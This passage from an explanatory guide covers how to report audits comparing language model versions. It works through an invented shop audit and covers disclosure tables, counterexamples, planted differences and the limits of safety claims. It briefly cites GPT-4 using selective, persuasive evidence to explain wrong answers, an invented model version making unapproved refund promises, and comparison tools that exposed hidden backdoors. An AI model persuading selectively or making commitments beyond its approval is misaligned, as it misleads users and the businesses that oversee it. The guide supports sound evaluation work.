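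The finding includes only what the auditor observed. It leaves out "version 4.2 is more generous", which is a claim about the model's character, and "version 4.2 ignores the refund policy", which is a claim about the cause.

A single well-chosen answer can make any hypothesis look certain, which is why the report includes a counterexample. Ajwani and colleagues had another language model look for persuasive techniques in 100 of GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers, and it found selective evidence in 79. An auditor can avoid selective evidence by picking the typical example at random from the supporting answers and printing a counterexample whenever there is one.

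Where the report states the limits also matters. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a warning about unusual inputs before an explanation instead of inside it, where fluent text could obscure it. In an audit report, that would mean describing the missed battery warning before the findings. They also suggest formats that make readers think for themselves. For example, an auditor could show readers a few unlabelled pairs of answers and ask what differs before revealing the finding. Lukassen and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such formats help.

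### What the report has to disclose

A reader needs some facts about the whole audit to interpret any single finding. The table lists these facts for the invented audit.

| Fact | Invented audit | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | Versions 4.1 and 4.2 with the shop's usual instructions, the same temperature (how random the answers are) and at most 600 tokens per answer | A difference can disappear, or arise, under other settings |
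| Prompt set | 1,000 English customer messages, 500 more for the narrowed hypothesis and 150 written follow-ups | Frequencies apply only to similar messages |
| Describer and judge | Exact versions and full instructions | A different judge may accept half or twice as many hypotheses |
| Hypotheses | 40 proposed, 33 tested on held-out data, 18 passed, 11 reported | Some hypotheses pass by chance, and more do when there are more tests |
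| Identical models | 37 proposed, none passed | It indicates how often the method reports differences that don't exist |
| Planted differences | Found at 10% and 2% of messages, missed at 0.2% | It indicates what the method overlooks |
| Not tested | Longer conversations, other languages, messages with photos | Silence about these cases isn't evidence that nothing changed |

Version names belong next to every quoted answer as well as in this list, because examples from several models are easy to mix up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contained a quote that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The company removed the quote a day after publication and corrected two mistyped model names.

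Readers need the total number of proposed hypotheses to judge how many findings could be due to chance. This number is easy to leave out because the rejected hypotheses seem irrelevant.

The problem is larger for methods that compare activations. Anthropic describes a tool for comparing models with different architectures as "not a silver bullet", because one comparison can produce thousands of features. An auditor who investigates 20 of them should report the total and how they chose the 20. Choosing the features with the most alarming labels is sensible if the aim is to find problems, but those features won't be a fair sample of what changed.

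### Decisions the report can support

Generated descriptions are safest to use for deciding where to test next, because a false lead only causes some extra testing. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope and colleagues propose using validated hypotheses to choose targeted prompts or ordinary benchmarks for follow-up. In the invented audit, the missed battery warning is also a lead. The shop could write 200 messages about product safety, since too few of its ordinary messages cover it.

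Findings can go into release notes once a count or human readers have confirmed them. The formatting changes that Kempf and colleagues found in the Gemini preview would have suited such notes because nobody had documented them. A note should state the conditions under which a finding holds, so the note for the shop's staff should refer to damaged items with order numbers, not to refunds in general.

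A report can also help someone choose between two models, though it can't establish which model's behaviour is better. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, the rates on the 500 new messages imply about 620 unapproved promises a day from version 4.2 and about 60 from version 4.1. From sampling error alone, the first figure could be anywhere from about 440 to 870. The auditor can supply these counts, but the shop has to supply the share of such refunds that staff approve. If staff approve nearly all of them, 4.2 just saves customers a wait. If they reject half, 4.2 makes about 310 promises a day that the shop must either honour or break.

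The report can't by itself support a claim that version 4.2 brought no harmful change. The held-out messages hardly help, because the judge checks them only for hypotheses that the describer has proposed and would miss a dangerous answer that fits none of them. The claim therefore rests on the 500 messages that the describer worked from. Even if the describer and the pipeline were certain to report any dangerous answer, which the battery example shows they aren't, finding none in 500 would leave rates of up to about 0.6% plausible, or 60 dangerous answers a day.

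The auditor could write that the method reported no change in safety advice on 500 customer messages, and that it missed a planted change affecting 0.2% of messages. To claim that version 4.2 is as safe as version 4.1, the auditor would need other evidence, such as tests designed for each serious harm, limits on what the model can do without approval, and monitoring after release.

### Use by developers and evaluators

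Developers have published research on these methods, including comparisons of their own models. Google DeepMind presents its agent's comparisons of Gemini models as part of an informal research update, not as an assessment of those models. Anthropic's tool for comparing different architectures comes from a project in its fellowship programme. Anthropic hopes such comparisons can automatically point developers to dangerous differences, and says earlier work of this kind has revealed hidden backdoors.

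Kempf and colleagues recommend adding output-based comparisons to established evaluations, both for checks before deployment and for outside testers. These publications describe experiments and proposals, and don't establish whether any developer or evaluator has relied on a generated description when deciding to release a model.
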